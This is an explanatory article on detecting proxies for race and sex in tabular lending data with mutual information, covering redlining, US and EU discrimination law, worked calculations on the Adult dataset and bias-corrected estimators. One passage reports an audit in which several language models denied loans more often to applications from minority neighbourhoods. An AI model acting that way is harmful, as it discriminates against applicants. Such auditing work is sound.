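# Using mutual information to detect proxies for protected attributes in tabular data

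## Why deleting race from the data is not enough

A proxy for a protected attribute is information that can stand in for a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids basing certain decisions. Banks have for decades used statistical models to decide who gets credit, and they commonly leave race out of the data. But other columns often contain much of the same information, and a model can use them instead. Reviewers therefore search the data for proxies before a model goes into use. One measure they use is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

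Tabular data has one row per person and one column per recorded fact. In a lender's table, each row is a loan application, and the columns might hold income, existing debts, the amount requested and the applicant's postal code. These columns are called features. Another column, the label, holds the outcome the lender wants to predict, such as whether a loan officer approved the application. A learning algorithm finds patterns in past rows that connect the features to the label and produces a model, a rule that predicts the label from a new applicant's features.

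If the table has a column for race, the simplest precaution is to delete it. Researchers call this blindness, or treatment parity. Tschantz (2022) reports in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that few of them favour it, because a learning algorithm can in effect reconstruct race from the remaining columns.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past applications, all from people with identical finances, half of them living in postal code A and half in postal code B. In A, 450 of the 500 applicants are white and 50 are Black. In B, 100 are white and 400 are Black. The lender's officers approved 80% of the white applicants and 50% of the Black applicants, and ignored addresses. The lender now deletes the race column and trains a model on the remaining data. Postal code is the only column left that helps predict approval, since the officers approved 385 of the 500 applicants in A (77%) and 280 of the 500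 in B (56%). The model therefore gives everyone in A a score of 77% and everyone in B a score of 56%. White applicants average 73% and Black applicants 58%, so about half of the officers' 30-point gap remains.

Turning scores into decisions can make matters worse. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 60%, all applicants in A get a loan and none in B do. The lender then approves 82% of the white applicants and 11% of the Black applicants, a gap more than twice as wide as the one the officers produced. It also rejects the hundred white applicants in B. Real tables are less extreme, because applicants' finances differ and also affect their scores. But real tables also have many more columns, and each one whose values differ between racial groups can add to what the postal code reveals about race.

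In the invented case, the bias came in through the label. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier study by one of its authors, which trained a model on real US mortgage applications from 2019. The model learned both the lenders' criteria and the racial bias in their decisions. Choosing a label that is not a loan officer's decision, such as repayment, does not solve the problem. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) that if the outcome itself is associated with a protected attribute, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association, whether or not the attribute is among its features.

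### Redlining and the postal code

Postal codes are the standard example because American lenders once deliberately sorted applicants by neighbourhood. Redlining means denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify for a loan. *Redlining*, a 2023 essay from Federal Reserve History, attributes a key role to the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that began insuring mortgages in 1934. Its staff held that no loan could be economically sound if Black people lived, or might come to live, in the neighbourhood, and its 1938 underwriting manual warned of the "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, by Price Fishback, Jonathan Rose and two co-authors, found little support for the many accounts that instead blame the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, whose maps marked the supposedly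 riskiest districts in red. Before the Corporation drew its maps, the Housing Administration was already refusing to insure mortgages in the low-income districts where most urban Black Americans lived, and the Corporation itself lent broadly in those districts. (Rose also contributed to the Federal Reserve essay, so the two sources are not independent.) The Fair Housing Act outlawed racially motivated redlining in 1968. A 1975 law requires lenders to disclose their mortgage data, and a 1977 law requires banks to serve the communities where they operate. Where neighbourhoods remain segregated, though, a postal code is still a good clue to race, and a model can use it even if nobody intends to discriminate.

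### Proxy capacity and proxy use

A simple proxy is one feature that can stand in for the protected attribute. For example, a column that records whether someone is a husband or a wife is a simple proxy for sex. A complex proxy is a set of features that reveal the attribute together, even if each looks harmless alone. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that used to admit only boys and later became co-educational. Neither attendance nor age alone reveals a person's sex, but everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. A reviewer reading a list of column names will easily miss a proxy like this.

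The word "proxy" also covers two different claims, which Tschantz illustrates with the sentences "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". Let S be the protected attribute, X a feature or set of features, and D the model's decision. The first sentence is about proxy capacity, which is how well someone could recover S from X. A reviewer can measure it from the data before any model exists. The second is about proxy use, which is the influence of X on D, and measuring it requires the model. In a simple linear model, the coefficient on X gives an indication. With more complicated models, a reviewer has to change X and see how the output changes.

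Models often make no use of information in their data that could predict a protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues mention face photographs, from which a modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour quite accurately. A system built on such photographs does not necessarily use that information to anyone's disadvantage.

Capacity is also a matter of degree, and it depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with the protected attribute across the state of Georgia but a strong one within Atlanta. Because analysts can choose among so many measures of association and so many populations, Tschantz worries about "proxy fishing", in which an auditor could accuse a great many columns of being proxies. The sensible response is to rank the features and look hardest at those with the most capacity, or those that also show other warning signs, such as use.

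A recent audit of mortgage decisions illustrates how much models can differ in their use of information about race, even when their inputs carry the same amount of it. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, submitted two versions of each of 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations to four openly available language models. The prompt never gave the applicant's race. The two versions differed only in the neighbourhood's relative income and the minority share of its population. One used the true figures, and the other used figures from a majority-white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level.

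Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the same applications with a white neighbourhood filled in. Mistral-7B, given the same fields, denied both versions at almost equal rates. But when it denied both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for denying the minority-neighbourhood one, so a reviewer who looked only at approvals would have underestimated its use of the proxy.

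The audit's prompt gave the models the minority share of the neighbourhood, which is about as blatant a proxy as a table can contain. The experiment is good evidence that a model can act on a proxy when race is absent, but weaker evidence about whether models infer race from ordinary financial columns. The four models were also small by 2026 standards, and the results don't show how larger ones would behave.

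### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Because it requires intent or an explicit classification, most scholars have assumed that deleting the attribute is enough to avoid it, unless somebody chose the remaining features to disadvantage a group. Redlining fits that exception, and the Federal Reserve Board classes it as disparate treatment even though the lender bases its decision on an address.

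The counterpart in EU law is direct discrimination, which requires no intent. It can also cover a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, as the EU's Court of Justice held of pregnancy and sex. Using a strong enough proxy can therefore amount to direct discrimination, for which the law allows hardly any justification. The courts have not settled how strong the proxy must be. Weerts and colleagues argue that such a claim needs both capacity and use. They offer their framework as a way to find warning signs, but don't promise that a model without any is lawful.

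Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in the EU, means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. A US lender can defend such a rule by showing business necessity, and a European company can argue that the rule is a proportionate means to a legitimate end. Most proxies that are merely correlated with race or sex raise questions of disparate impact.

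### How lenders review features

Deleting the race column settles little under either doctrine, and lenders under US supervision do more than that. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people from dozens of organisations who do or oversee this work: eleven engineers, ten third parties such as vendors, seven lawyers and seven regulators. The interviews lasted up to an hour, with separate questions for each profession. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

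Every interviewee at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending unit. Several said that a new model first gets a risk rating, which determines how much testing it undergoes, and that models close to the consumer, such as those for underwriting and pricing, get the most. Feature review tests for disparate treatment. According to one interviewee, most firms start with a qualitative check, in which reviewers look for features that are themselves protected and ask whether the others have an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. A quantitative check then identifies features that are, in one lawyer's words, "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". A former regulator had often seen institutions keep the results as coloured lists. Red features are barred from models, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship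 to credit. The riskiest models go on to a separate review for disparate impact.

Black and colleagues report no agreed measure or cut-off for "highly", and regulators have not supplied one. Another lawyer, speaking of discrimination tests more generally, complained of "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance". Two lenders could therefore apply the same policy to the same column and classify it differently.

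Outside mortgages, lenders generally have no record of their customers' race, so reviewers estimate it, often by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses surname and address. Many firms let only the reviewers see these estimates, not the people who build the models.

The study is more reliable on how the work is done than on how many firms do it well. The researchers recruited interviewees through professional networks and referrals, and spoke to nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators. Interviewees with legal exposure may also have described their procedures more favorably than was accurate. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator in this field, removed disparate-impact liability from its credit regulation. Courts, however, have consistently read the underlying statute as prohibiting disparate impact.

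Mutual information is one way to put a number on "highly correlated", and it has the advantage of working for categories such as postal codes, where an ordinary correlation coefficient makes no sense. A reviewer who adopts it faces these tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Calculate how much each feature reveals about the protected attribute.
2. Work out how much of the result is an accident of the sample, since a finite table makes even unrelated columns look slightly informative.
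3. Set the value above which a feature needs closer review, with care for groups that make up only a small part of the data.
4. Test combinations of features for complex proxies.
5. Find out whether the model uses the flagged features in its decisions.
6. Separate the features that merely stand in for the protected attribute from those that predict the outcome for a legitimate reason.
7. Compare the findings with the model's approval rates for each group, which are the basis of disparate-impact tests.
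8. Decide whether to keep, alter or remove each flagged feature, and write down why.

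## Calculating mutual information from a table of counts

A reviewer needs only a contingency table to calculate how much a column reveals about a protected attribute. The table counts the people with each combination of column value and attribute value. For the lender with two postal codes, it would have four cells. Real tables have more, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Entropy, and how much of it a feature removes

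Information theory treats information as surprise. Learning that an event with probability p happened yields ln(1/p) nats, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a certain event yields nothing and a rare one yields a lot. Scarlett (2025), in the university lecture notes *CS5275 Lecture 8*, explains that the logarithm is used because, apart from the choice of unit, it is the only continuous function that gives zero for a certain event, gives more for a less likely one, and lets the information from independent events add up.

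Entropy is the average surprise:

H(S) = Σ P(s) ln(1/P(s))

Here P(s) is the share of people in group s, and the sum runs over all the groups. H(S) is the uncertainty about a person's group before knowing anything else about them. It is zero if everyone belongs to the same group, and it is highest when the groups are the same size. With two equal groups it is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, once X is known:

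H(S|X) = Σ P(x) H(S|X=x)

The conditional entropy of S given X is the average entropy of S within each group of people who share a value of X, weighted by the number of people in each group.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, or the average reduction in uncertainty about S from knowing X:

I(X;S) = H(S) − H(S|X)

I(X;S) is zero only if X and S are independent. The uncertainty about S that remains once X is known cannot be negative, so I(X;S) is at most H(S), and it equals H(S) only if X determines everyone's group.

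Conditional mutual information is what X still reveals about S to someone who already knows a third variable, E:

I(X;S|E) = H(S|E) − H(S|X,E)

A reviewer can calculate the conditional mutual information of X and S given E by splitting the table by E, finding the mutual information of X and S within each part, and averaging the results, weighted by the size of each part.

### Relationship and sex in the Adult data

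Researchers on algorithmic fairness often use a table called Adult. Its rows are respondents to the March 1994 US Current Population Survey, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Weerts and colleagues used the table to demonstrate a search for proxies and published the full counts for sex and "relationship", a column that records how each person is related to the householder. The counts cover 48,842 people, of whom 16,192 are women and 32,650 are men.

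Women are 33.2% of the total and men 66.8%, so the entropy of sex is 0.332 × ln(1/0.332) + 0.668 × ln(1/0.668), or 0.635 nats. We then repeat this calculation within each category of relationship. Among the "Unmarried", for example, 76.6% are women and 23.4% are men, so the entropy is 0.544 nats.

| Relationship | Women | Men | Entropy of sex within the category (nats) | Share of all people | Entropy × share |
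|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 1 | 19,715 | 0.001 | 40.4% | 0.0002 |
| Not in family | 5,870 | 6,713 | 0.691 | 25.8% | 0.1780 |
| Own child | 3,376 | 4,205 | 0.687 | 15.5% | 0.1067 |
| Unmarried | 3,928 | 1,197 | 0.544 | 10.5% | 0.0570 |
| Wife | 2,328 | 3 | 0.010 | 4.8% | 0.0005 |
| Other relative | 689 | 817 | 0.690 | 3.1% | 0.0213 |

The last column adds up to 0.364 nats, which is the uncertainty about sex that remains once relationship is known. The mutual information is therefore 0.635 − 0.364, or about 0.272 nats. Software usually calculates it differently. The function *mutual_info_score* in the Python library scikit-learn multiplies each cell's share of the total by the logarithm of the ratio between the cell's count and the count expected if sex and relationship were independent, then adds up the results. Male husbands alone contribute 0.163 nats.

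Knowing a person's relationship category removes 0.272 of the 0.635 nats of uncertainty about their sex, or 43%. This percentage is a share of entropy, not a measure of accuracy. Always guessing "man" would be right for about 67% of these people, and guessing the more common sex in each person's relationship category would be right for about 77%.

The 43% is also an average over very different cases. For the husbands and wives, who make up 45% of the table, relationship almost determines S. For the 44% in the categories "Not in family", "Own child" and "Other relative", knowing relationship increases the uncertainty about S, because those categories are closer to an even split than the whole population is. A single value of X can do this even though mutual information is never negative.

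This averaging can hide a strong link that holds for only one group. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a country without same-sex marriage, where gay people are almost all recorded as never married, while straight people may be single, married, divorced or widowed. The mutual information between marital status and sexual orientation would be limited, even though being gay almost determines a person's recorded marital status. Weerts and colleagues recommend looking at the contingency table as well as the score.

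### Why the unit and the ceiling matter

For relationship and sex, Weerts and colleagues report a score of 0.271, which differs from the recomputed value only in the last digit. The score is in nats, and in bits the same table gives 0.392. In nats, no feature could score more than 0.635 for sex, even if it reproduced the sex column exactly. Weerts and colleagues describe mutual information as running from 0, for independent variables, to 1, for interchangeable ones, and they note that none of their scores is close to 1. That scale makes 0.271 look more modest than it is.

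For an attribute with two groups, the maximum mutual information is 1 only if the unit is the bit and the groups are equal in size. With five equal groups, the maximum would be 2.32 bits. The misreading did little harm here because the researchers also examined the counts and concluded that the relationship feature has a strong capacity to stand in for sex. A lender that screens hundreds of columns by score alone would not have that check. If it reviewed every feature scoring above 0.3, it would review relationship only if the scores were in bits rather than nats.

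Dividing by the ceiling solves both problems, since the unit cancels out and the result does run from 0 to 1. For race, the ceiling depends on the size of the five groups in the Adult data. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives their shares as 85.5%, 9.6%, 3.1%, 1.0% and 0.8%, which makes the entropy of race about 0.551 nats. It is low for an attribute with five groups because so many of the respondents were white. The four highest scores that Weerts and colleagues found then look like this:

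| Feature | Protected attribute | Mutual information (nats) | Share of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Sex | 0.271 | 43% |
| Marital status | Sex | 0.112 | 18% |
| Occupation | Sex | 0.099 | 16% |
| Native country | Race | 0.094 | 17% |

Occupation has a higher score in nats than native country but a lower share of entropy, because native country is scored against race, which has less entropy. The other eight pairs in the analysis, which also covered education and class of employer, each have a share of about 3% or less.

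The relationship column scores higher than marital status mainly because it separates "Husband" from "Wife". Merging the two into a single category, "Spouse", lowers the relationship score from 0.272 to 0.120 nats, close to the score for marital status. Merging categories can never raise the mutual information, because processing one variable cannot add information about another.

Because mutual information is an average, values of native country such as Laos are too rare to move the score much, even though all 23 people from Laos are in the Asian and Pacific Islander group.

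### Other ways to normalise

Some tools divide by something other than H(S). Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, list four other denominators: the arithmetic mean of the two entropies, their geometric mean, the larger of the two and the smaller. The choice makes a big difference here because the entropy of relationship, 1.494 nats, is much larger than that of sex. Dividing the same 0.272 nats by the arithmetic mean, the most common choice, gives 0.26. The geometric mean gives 0.28, the larger entropy gives 0.18, and the smaller, which here is the entropy of sex, gives 0.43.

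Jerdee and colleagues object to all four because the denominator can change with the feature under test. Suppose someone tossed a coin for each person in the Adult data and split each relationship category by the result, so that "Husband" became "Husband, heads" and "Husband, tails". The column would contain exactly as much information about sex as before, but its score with the arithmetic mean would fall from 0.26 to 0.19. A detailed column such as postal code would also score lower merely because it has many values. Dividing by H(S) alone leaves the ranking of features unchanged, and Jerdee and colleagues state that it is the only normalisation that does so while giving a perfect match a score of 1. They concede that the arithmetic mean sometimes helps by accident, because columns with many values score too high in small samples, but they prefer to correct that error directly.

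Discrimination audits use these scales. *A Normative approach to Attest Digital Discrimination* (2020) describes a tool that searches for hidden proxies using scikit-learn's normalised mutual information. The tool was tried on Adult and other datasets with a minimum score of 0.6. The relationship column would score below 0.6 for sex under any of the four denominators, even though its values include "husband" and "wife".

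### The chain rule

A model sees many features at once, and their scores cannot simply be added up. The chain rule gives the correct total for two features:

I(X1,X2;S) = I(X1;S) + I(X2;S|X1)

The information that X1 and X2 together give about the protected attribute is the information X1 gives alone plus the information X2 adds once X1 is known. Each further feature adds only the information that the earlier ones did not give.

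The mutual information that two columns together have with a protected attribute cannot, in general, be found by adding their separate values. In the Adult data, for example, the relationship column has 0.272 nats of mutual information with sex. Software that prepares data for a model often replaces such a column with several yes/no columns. The column for husbands has 0.225 nats of mutual information with sex and the column for wives has 0.055, which add up to 0.280. The two columns together cannot have more than 0.272 nats, because both are derived from the relationship column.

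The two columns give overlapping information about sex, since 56% of the people who are not husbands are women. Among these 29,126 people, the wife column gives 0.049 nats of information about sex. Among the husbands it gives none, because none of them is a wife. Weighting the two groups by size gives I(X2;S|X1) = 0.029 nats. Adding this to the 0.225 nats from the husband column gives the correct total, which is 0.255 nats when the unrounded values are added. Starting with the wife column gives the same total, as 0.055 + 0.200.

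A reviewer should therefore calculate the score on the original column. Scored separately, the wife column accounts for only 9% of the entropy of sex and might pass a review that the original column would fail. The conditional term can also be larger than the feature's own score, which is how two features that look harmless separately become a complex proxy together.

### Correlation and Cramér's V

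Pearson's correlation coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two numerical columns follow a straight line. It is unsuitable for categories such as postal codes, and it can miss numerical relationships that are not roughly linear.

Suppose a lender offers small, medium and large loans, coded 1, 2 and 3, and a third of applicants want each size. Women are 80% of applicants for small loans, 20% for medium loans and 80% for large loans. The average code is 2 for both women and men, so the correlation between loan size and sex is zero. Yet a model could guess sex quite well from loan size. Knowing the loan size reduces the entropy of sex from 0.673 to 0.500 nats, so the mutual information is 0.173 nats, or 26% of the original entropy.

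Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, shows the same weakness of correlation on 10,000 simulated records, a fifth of them from the protected group. In one simulation, the group was concentrated in a narrow band near the middle of the feature's range, where it made up 83% of the records, compared with 13% elsewhere. The correlation was 0.02, but the mutual information was 0.098 nats, about 20% of the entropy of group membership. Sharma argues against mutual information too, because it scored another feature, which rose smoothly with group membership, twice as high, even though both features had an equally revealing region. Upstart has applied for patents on an alternative test that looks for the most revealing region. For a first ranking of features, though, 20% is high enough to flag the feature.

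Cramér's V handles categories and curved relationships as well as mutual information does. It starts from the chi-squared statistic, which compares each count in the table with the count one would expect if the columns were independent:

V = √(χ² / (n(m − 1)))

Here n is the number of people and m is the number of categories in whichever column has fewer. V runs from 0 to 1 whatever the size of the groups, and for two yes/no columns it equals the absolute value of the correlation coefficient. It is 0.58 in the loan example and 0.65 for relationship and sex in the Adult data. The 0.65 is much larger than the 43% share of entropy because V is a square root. Its square is 0.42, almost the same as that share.

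So for a single column the two measures will often lead to the same conclusion, and V has the more convenient scale. The better reason to choose mutual information is the chain rule, which has no equivalent for V. It lets a reviewer calculate what a feature adds to other features, or what it still reveals once a legitimate factor such as income is known.

### Symmetry and cause

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;S) equals I(S;X). Knowing someone's relationship reduces uncertainty about their sex by 0.272 nats, and knowing their sex reduces uncertainty about relationship by the same amount. This is a smaller share of the entropy of relationship (only 18%) than of sex, because relationship is more uncertain to begin with. Jerdee and colleagues illustrate the difference with places, since the city where someone lives determines the country but not the reverse.

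Neither the score nor the shares show what causes what. Weerts and colleagues diagram two causal structures that would each produce an association between a feature and a protected attribute. In one, a third factor influences both. In the other, the attribute also influences the feature directly. Some researchers reserve the word "proxy" for features that the attribute influences, but both structures could produce the same contingency table and therefore the same mutual information.

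The distinction may matter in a European court. Weerts and colleagues read the case law on direct discrimination as showing that courts often ask whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected attribute. The answer is clear for relationship, since a husband would be recorded as a wife if he were a woman, and they consider the husband and wife categories almost certainly "inextricably linked" to sex. They doubt that the link between native country and race would count. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017, in *Jyske Finans*, that a person's country of birth does not by itself justify presuming that the person belongs to a particular ethnic group.

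## Estimating mutual information from a sample

The scores in the previous section are plug-in estimates, calculated by using the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities. This works well for relationship and sex in the Adult data, where 48,842 people fall into only six relationship categories. But when a column has many categories or the table has few rows, the plug-in estimate is too high on average, so a column unrelated to the protected attribute can look like a proxy.

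### Why chance looks like information

Account numbers are the extreme case. Each number belongs to one person, so each category contains only one value of S. For any protected attribute S, the plug-in estimate therefore equals H(S), the value for a perfect proxy.

Suppose that each category holds two people and that a coin toss decides each person's group. On average, half the pairs will match and have zero entropy, while the other half will be split and have an entropy of 0.693 nats. The mean entropy is 0.347 nats, so the column seems to remove half the uncertainty even though it is unrelated to group. Larger categories reduce the error but don't eliminate it, because a finite sample almost never has exactly the same proportions as the population. A departure in either direction counts as information, so the errors don't cancel.

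Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the approximate size of the error from an older result. A plug-in entropy is too low by about (number of categories − 1)/(2N), where N is the number of records. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S), where H(X,S) is the entropy of the two columns combined into one. If X has r values and S has s, the combined column has rs, and the three errors add up to

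−(r − 1)/(2N) − (s − 1)/(2N) + (rs − 1)/(2N) = (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N)

The combined column has the most categories and therefore the largest error, and subtracting its entropy pushes the result up.

With 1,000 categories, two protected groups and 10,000 records, the bias from noise alone is 999/20,000, or about 0.050 nats. That is 7% of the entropy of S if the groups are equal in size, and 15% if one of them makes up a tenth of the records. In the Adult data, the estimated mutual information between occupation and sex was 0.099 nats, only about twice this bias.

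The same bias inflates the scores of columns that do carry information about the protected attribute. In Bâ's example, a motor insurance table with three age classes and four levels of claim severity, the true mutual information between age and severity is 0.0097 nats. In samples of 100 drivers, the plug-in estimate is on average about 0.03 nats too high, an error about three times the true value.

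### Subtracting the bias

The Miller-Madow correction subtracts (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2N) from the plug-in estimate. For relationship and sex it removes 0.00005 nats, which is negligible. Bâ recommends the correction for samples of up to 200 and considers it optional from 500. That advice suits a table with twelve cells, but the column with 1,000 categories needs the correction even at 10,000 records. The number of records per category is therefore a better guide to whether the correction is needed than the total number of records.

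The correction is too small when categories hold very few people. If each of the 1,000 categories holds exactly ten people and the groups are equal, the average error is 0.053 nats by direct calculation, while the formula gives 0.050. With one person per category, the true error is 0.693 nats, while the formula gives 0.50. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) describes the search for an estimator that is roughly unbiased in small samples as an open field.

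Adjusted mutual information replaces the approximation with an exact average. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, worked out the expected score, E, if people were assigned to categories at random while every category and every group kept its size. They also showed why it matters. When they compared random groupings of the same data with a fixed reference grouping, the normalised score rose with the number of categories, although none of the groupings contained any information. Their adjusted score is

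(I − E) / (average of H(X) and H(S) − E)

Adjusted mutual information averages zero for unrelated columns and equals 1 for a perfect match. Scikit-learn's *adjusted_mutual_info_score* normalizes by the arithmetic mean of the two entropies by default, which has the drawback that Jerdee and colleagues identified. For proxies, (I − E)/(H(S) − E) is easier to interpret because it is the share of S's entropy that X explains, corrected for chance. Setting the function's averaging method to "min" gives this version whenever S has less entropy than X.

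### The permutation test

A permutation test uses the reviewer's own table to find out what chance would produce:

1. Calculate the score of the feature.
2. Shuffle the column for S, leaving the feature as it is. Every category and every group keeps its size, but any link between them is gone.
3. Calculate the score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as high as the real table. If there are b of them out of m, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).
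6. Subtract the average shuffled score from the real one to estimate how much the feature reveals beyond chance.

*Nonparametric independence testing via mutual information* (2017) proves that a permutation test based on mutual information keeps its false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of shuffles. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026), which measures how much recolouring a medical image changes an AI model's answers, reports the plug-in score minus the permutation average as its effect size and uses the test to decide whether there is dependence.

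In *The permutation test for feature selection by mutual information*, François, Wertz and Verleysen tried the test on 500 generated records with ten features, of which only the first five affected the outcome. The strongest of those five scored 0.218, and the other four scored between 0.05 and 0.08. The cut-off for each feature was its highest score in 1,000 shuffles, which ranged from 0.030 to 0.059. Only the five features that affected the outcome scored above their cut-offs.

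The extra 1 in the p-value is easy to leave out. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that many published genetic analyses used b/m, which can be exactly zero. A p-value of zero makes no sense because the real arrangement is itself one of the possible shuffles. The error is tiny for a single test but serious when a reviewer runs thousands.

The test also assumes that the records are independent. If the same person has applied for five loans, the table contains five copies of that person's race and address, and shuffling the rows separately underestimates how much mutual information can arise by chance. Keeping one application per person avoids this.

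### The G-test, and what significance means

For tables with well-filled cells, a classical test gives nearly the same answer without any shuffling. The G-test of independence compares the count observed in each cell, O, with the count expected if the columns were independent:

G = 2 Σ O ln(O / expected count)

If p(x,s) is the share of records in a cell, then O is N × p(x,s) and the expected count is N × p(x) × p(s). The N inside the logarithm cancels out, which leaves

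G = 2N Σ p(x,s) ln( p(x,s) / (p(x)p(s)) ) = 2N × I

The G statistic is 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats, where N is the number of records. Multiplying a score in bits by 0.693 converts it to nats. If the columns are independent, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (r − 1)(s − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is also (r − 1)(s − 1), and dividing it by 2N gives the bias formula.

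The chi-squared approximation fails in sparse tables. If a column unrelated to the protected attribute has 1,000 categories of ten people each, and the attribute splits people into two equal groups, chance alone produces an average estimate of 0.053 nats. The chi-squared distribution puts the 5% cut-off at 0.054, so the G-test would flag nearly 40% of such columns instead of 5%. Shuffling puts the cut-off at about 0.057.

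For relationship and sex, G is about 26,500, and anything above 11 is significant at the 5% level. But in a large table, almost any relationship is significant. Suppose a lender has a million applications, half from women, and a column is "yes" for 50.7% of women and 49.3% of men. The mutual information is about 0.0001 nats and G is 196, far above the cut-off of 3.8. Yet guessing applicants' sex from the column would be right only 50.7% of the time. Ross (2014) points out in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* that, with enough data, the p-value of even a slight relationship becomes arbitrarily small, while the mutual information settles at a fixed value.

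A significance test checks whether a feature carries any information about the protected attribute, and the corrected mutual information score estimates how much. In a small table, a real proxy may fail the test because there are too few records.

P-values are also a poor way to rank features. *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) shows that ranking by significance is unbiased among features unrelated to the protected attribute, but is biased towards columns with more records or fewer categories when the relationships are real.

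### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap shows how much the score would vary from sample to sample. The reviewer draws N records from the table at random, allowing the same record to come up more than once, calculates the score, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The usual 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these scores.

A bootstrap percentile interval is misleading for mutual information because resampling adds the bias a second time. For example, if a column with 1,000 categories is unrelated to the protected attribute, its true score is zero, but its plug-in estimate might be about 0.053. Its bootstrap scores would then cluster around 0.1, so the interval would exclude both the true value and the estimate itself. The gap between the average bootstrap score and the original estimate estimates the bias. Moving the interval down by twice that gap removes both the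 original bias and the bias added by resampling.

### Grouping rare categories

Merging rare categories, for example by grouping postal codes into larger districts, reduces the bias. Merging the 1,000 categories into 50 lowers the expected error from 0.050 to 0.0025 nats.

Merging can also destroy real information. In the Adult data, putting every country with fewer than 30 people into "Other" would hide the link between Laos and race. Merging by meaning, for example into regions, is better than merging by size alone. The reviewer should also choose the groups without looking at S, because merging categories that happen to have similar racial compositions would preserve the chance differences while lowering the correction for them.

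### Continuous features

Few applicants have exactly the same income or debt, so the common solution is to sort the values into bins, such as ten income bands, and treat each bin as a category. The estimate depends on the width of the bins. Ross notes that it equals the entropy of S with one person per bin and is zero with everyone in one bin. The right width lies somewhere in between, but it can't be determined from the data. In Ross's simulations with 10,000 records, the best bins held about 100 records for one distribution and about 600 for another, although the group frequencies were the same.

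Nearest-neighbour estimators avoid bins. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) introduced the best-known one. It is designed for two continuous variables, so it would suit a protected attribute such as age. For each person, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest person, measured on both variables together, then counts how many people lie within that distance on each variable separately. These counts are lower when the variables are more strongly related.

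Ross adapted the method to a continuous feature and a categorical S, which is the usual case in a search for proxies. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants belong to a minority, and k is 3. For one minority applicant, the method finds the third-closest minority applicant by income, then counts all the applicants, from either group, who are at least that close. If income revealed nothing, there would be about 15. If there are only 5, minority applicants are concentrated around that income. The estimate is

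I = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − average of ψ(Nₛ) − average of ψ(m)

Here Nₛ is the size of the person's own group, m is the count of close applicants, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm except for small numbers. The applicant with a count of 5 contributes 1.03 nats to the average, and one with a count of 15 contributes −0.14.

Ross's estimator was accurate with k set to 3, and no single bin size beat it on both distributions. But the test data were artificial and had no repeated values. Real applicant data do have them, because applicants round their incomes and many have debts of exactly zero. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy study, warns that repeated values can seriously bias nearest-neighbour estimates unless the analyst handles them, for example by adding a little noise.

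Bins are still useful in a review because they produce a contingency table that a lawyer can read and that the G-test applies to directly. A sensible compromise is to use a few bins with equal numbers of people, record how the bins were chosen, and check the score against a nearest-neighbour estimate.

### What scikit-learn calculates

Many reviewers will use scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif*, which scores every feature in a table against a categorical column, in nats. By default, the function treats every column of an ordinary table as continuous and applies Ross's estimator with three neighbours. It replaces negative results with zero. The feature selection changes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) do not include any to this function.

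The default is wrong for categories because it treats their codes as quantities. If a reviewer codes "clerk" as 1, "driver" as 2 and "nurse" as 3, the function treats a driver as halfway between a clerk and a nurse. It adds a tiny amount of random noise to the codes so that no two are identical, then searches for neighbours along the number line (scikit-learn, *_mutual_info.py*). For common categories, the search finds enough people with the same code and the score is roughly right, which makes the mistake hard to notice. For rare categories, it runs out of people in the same group and includes people with neighbouring codes, so the score depends on how the reviewer numbered the categories.

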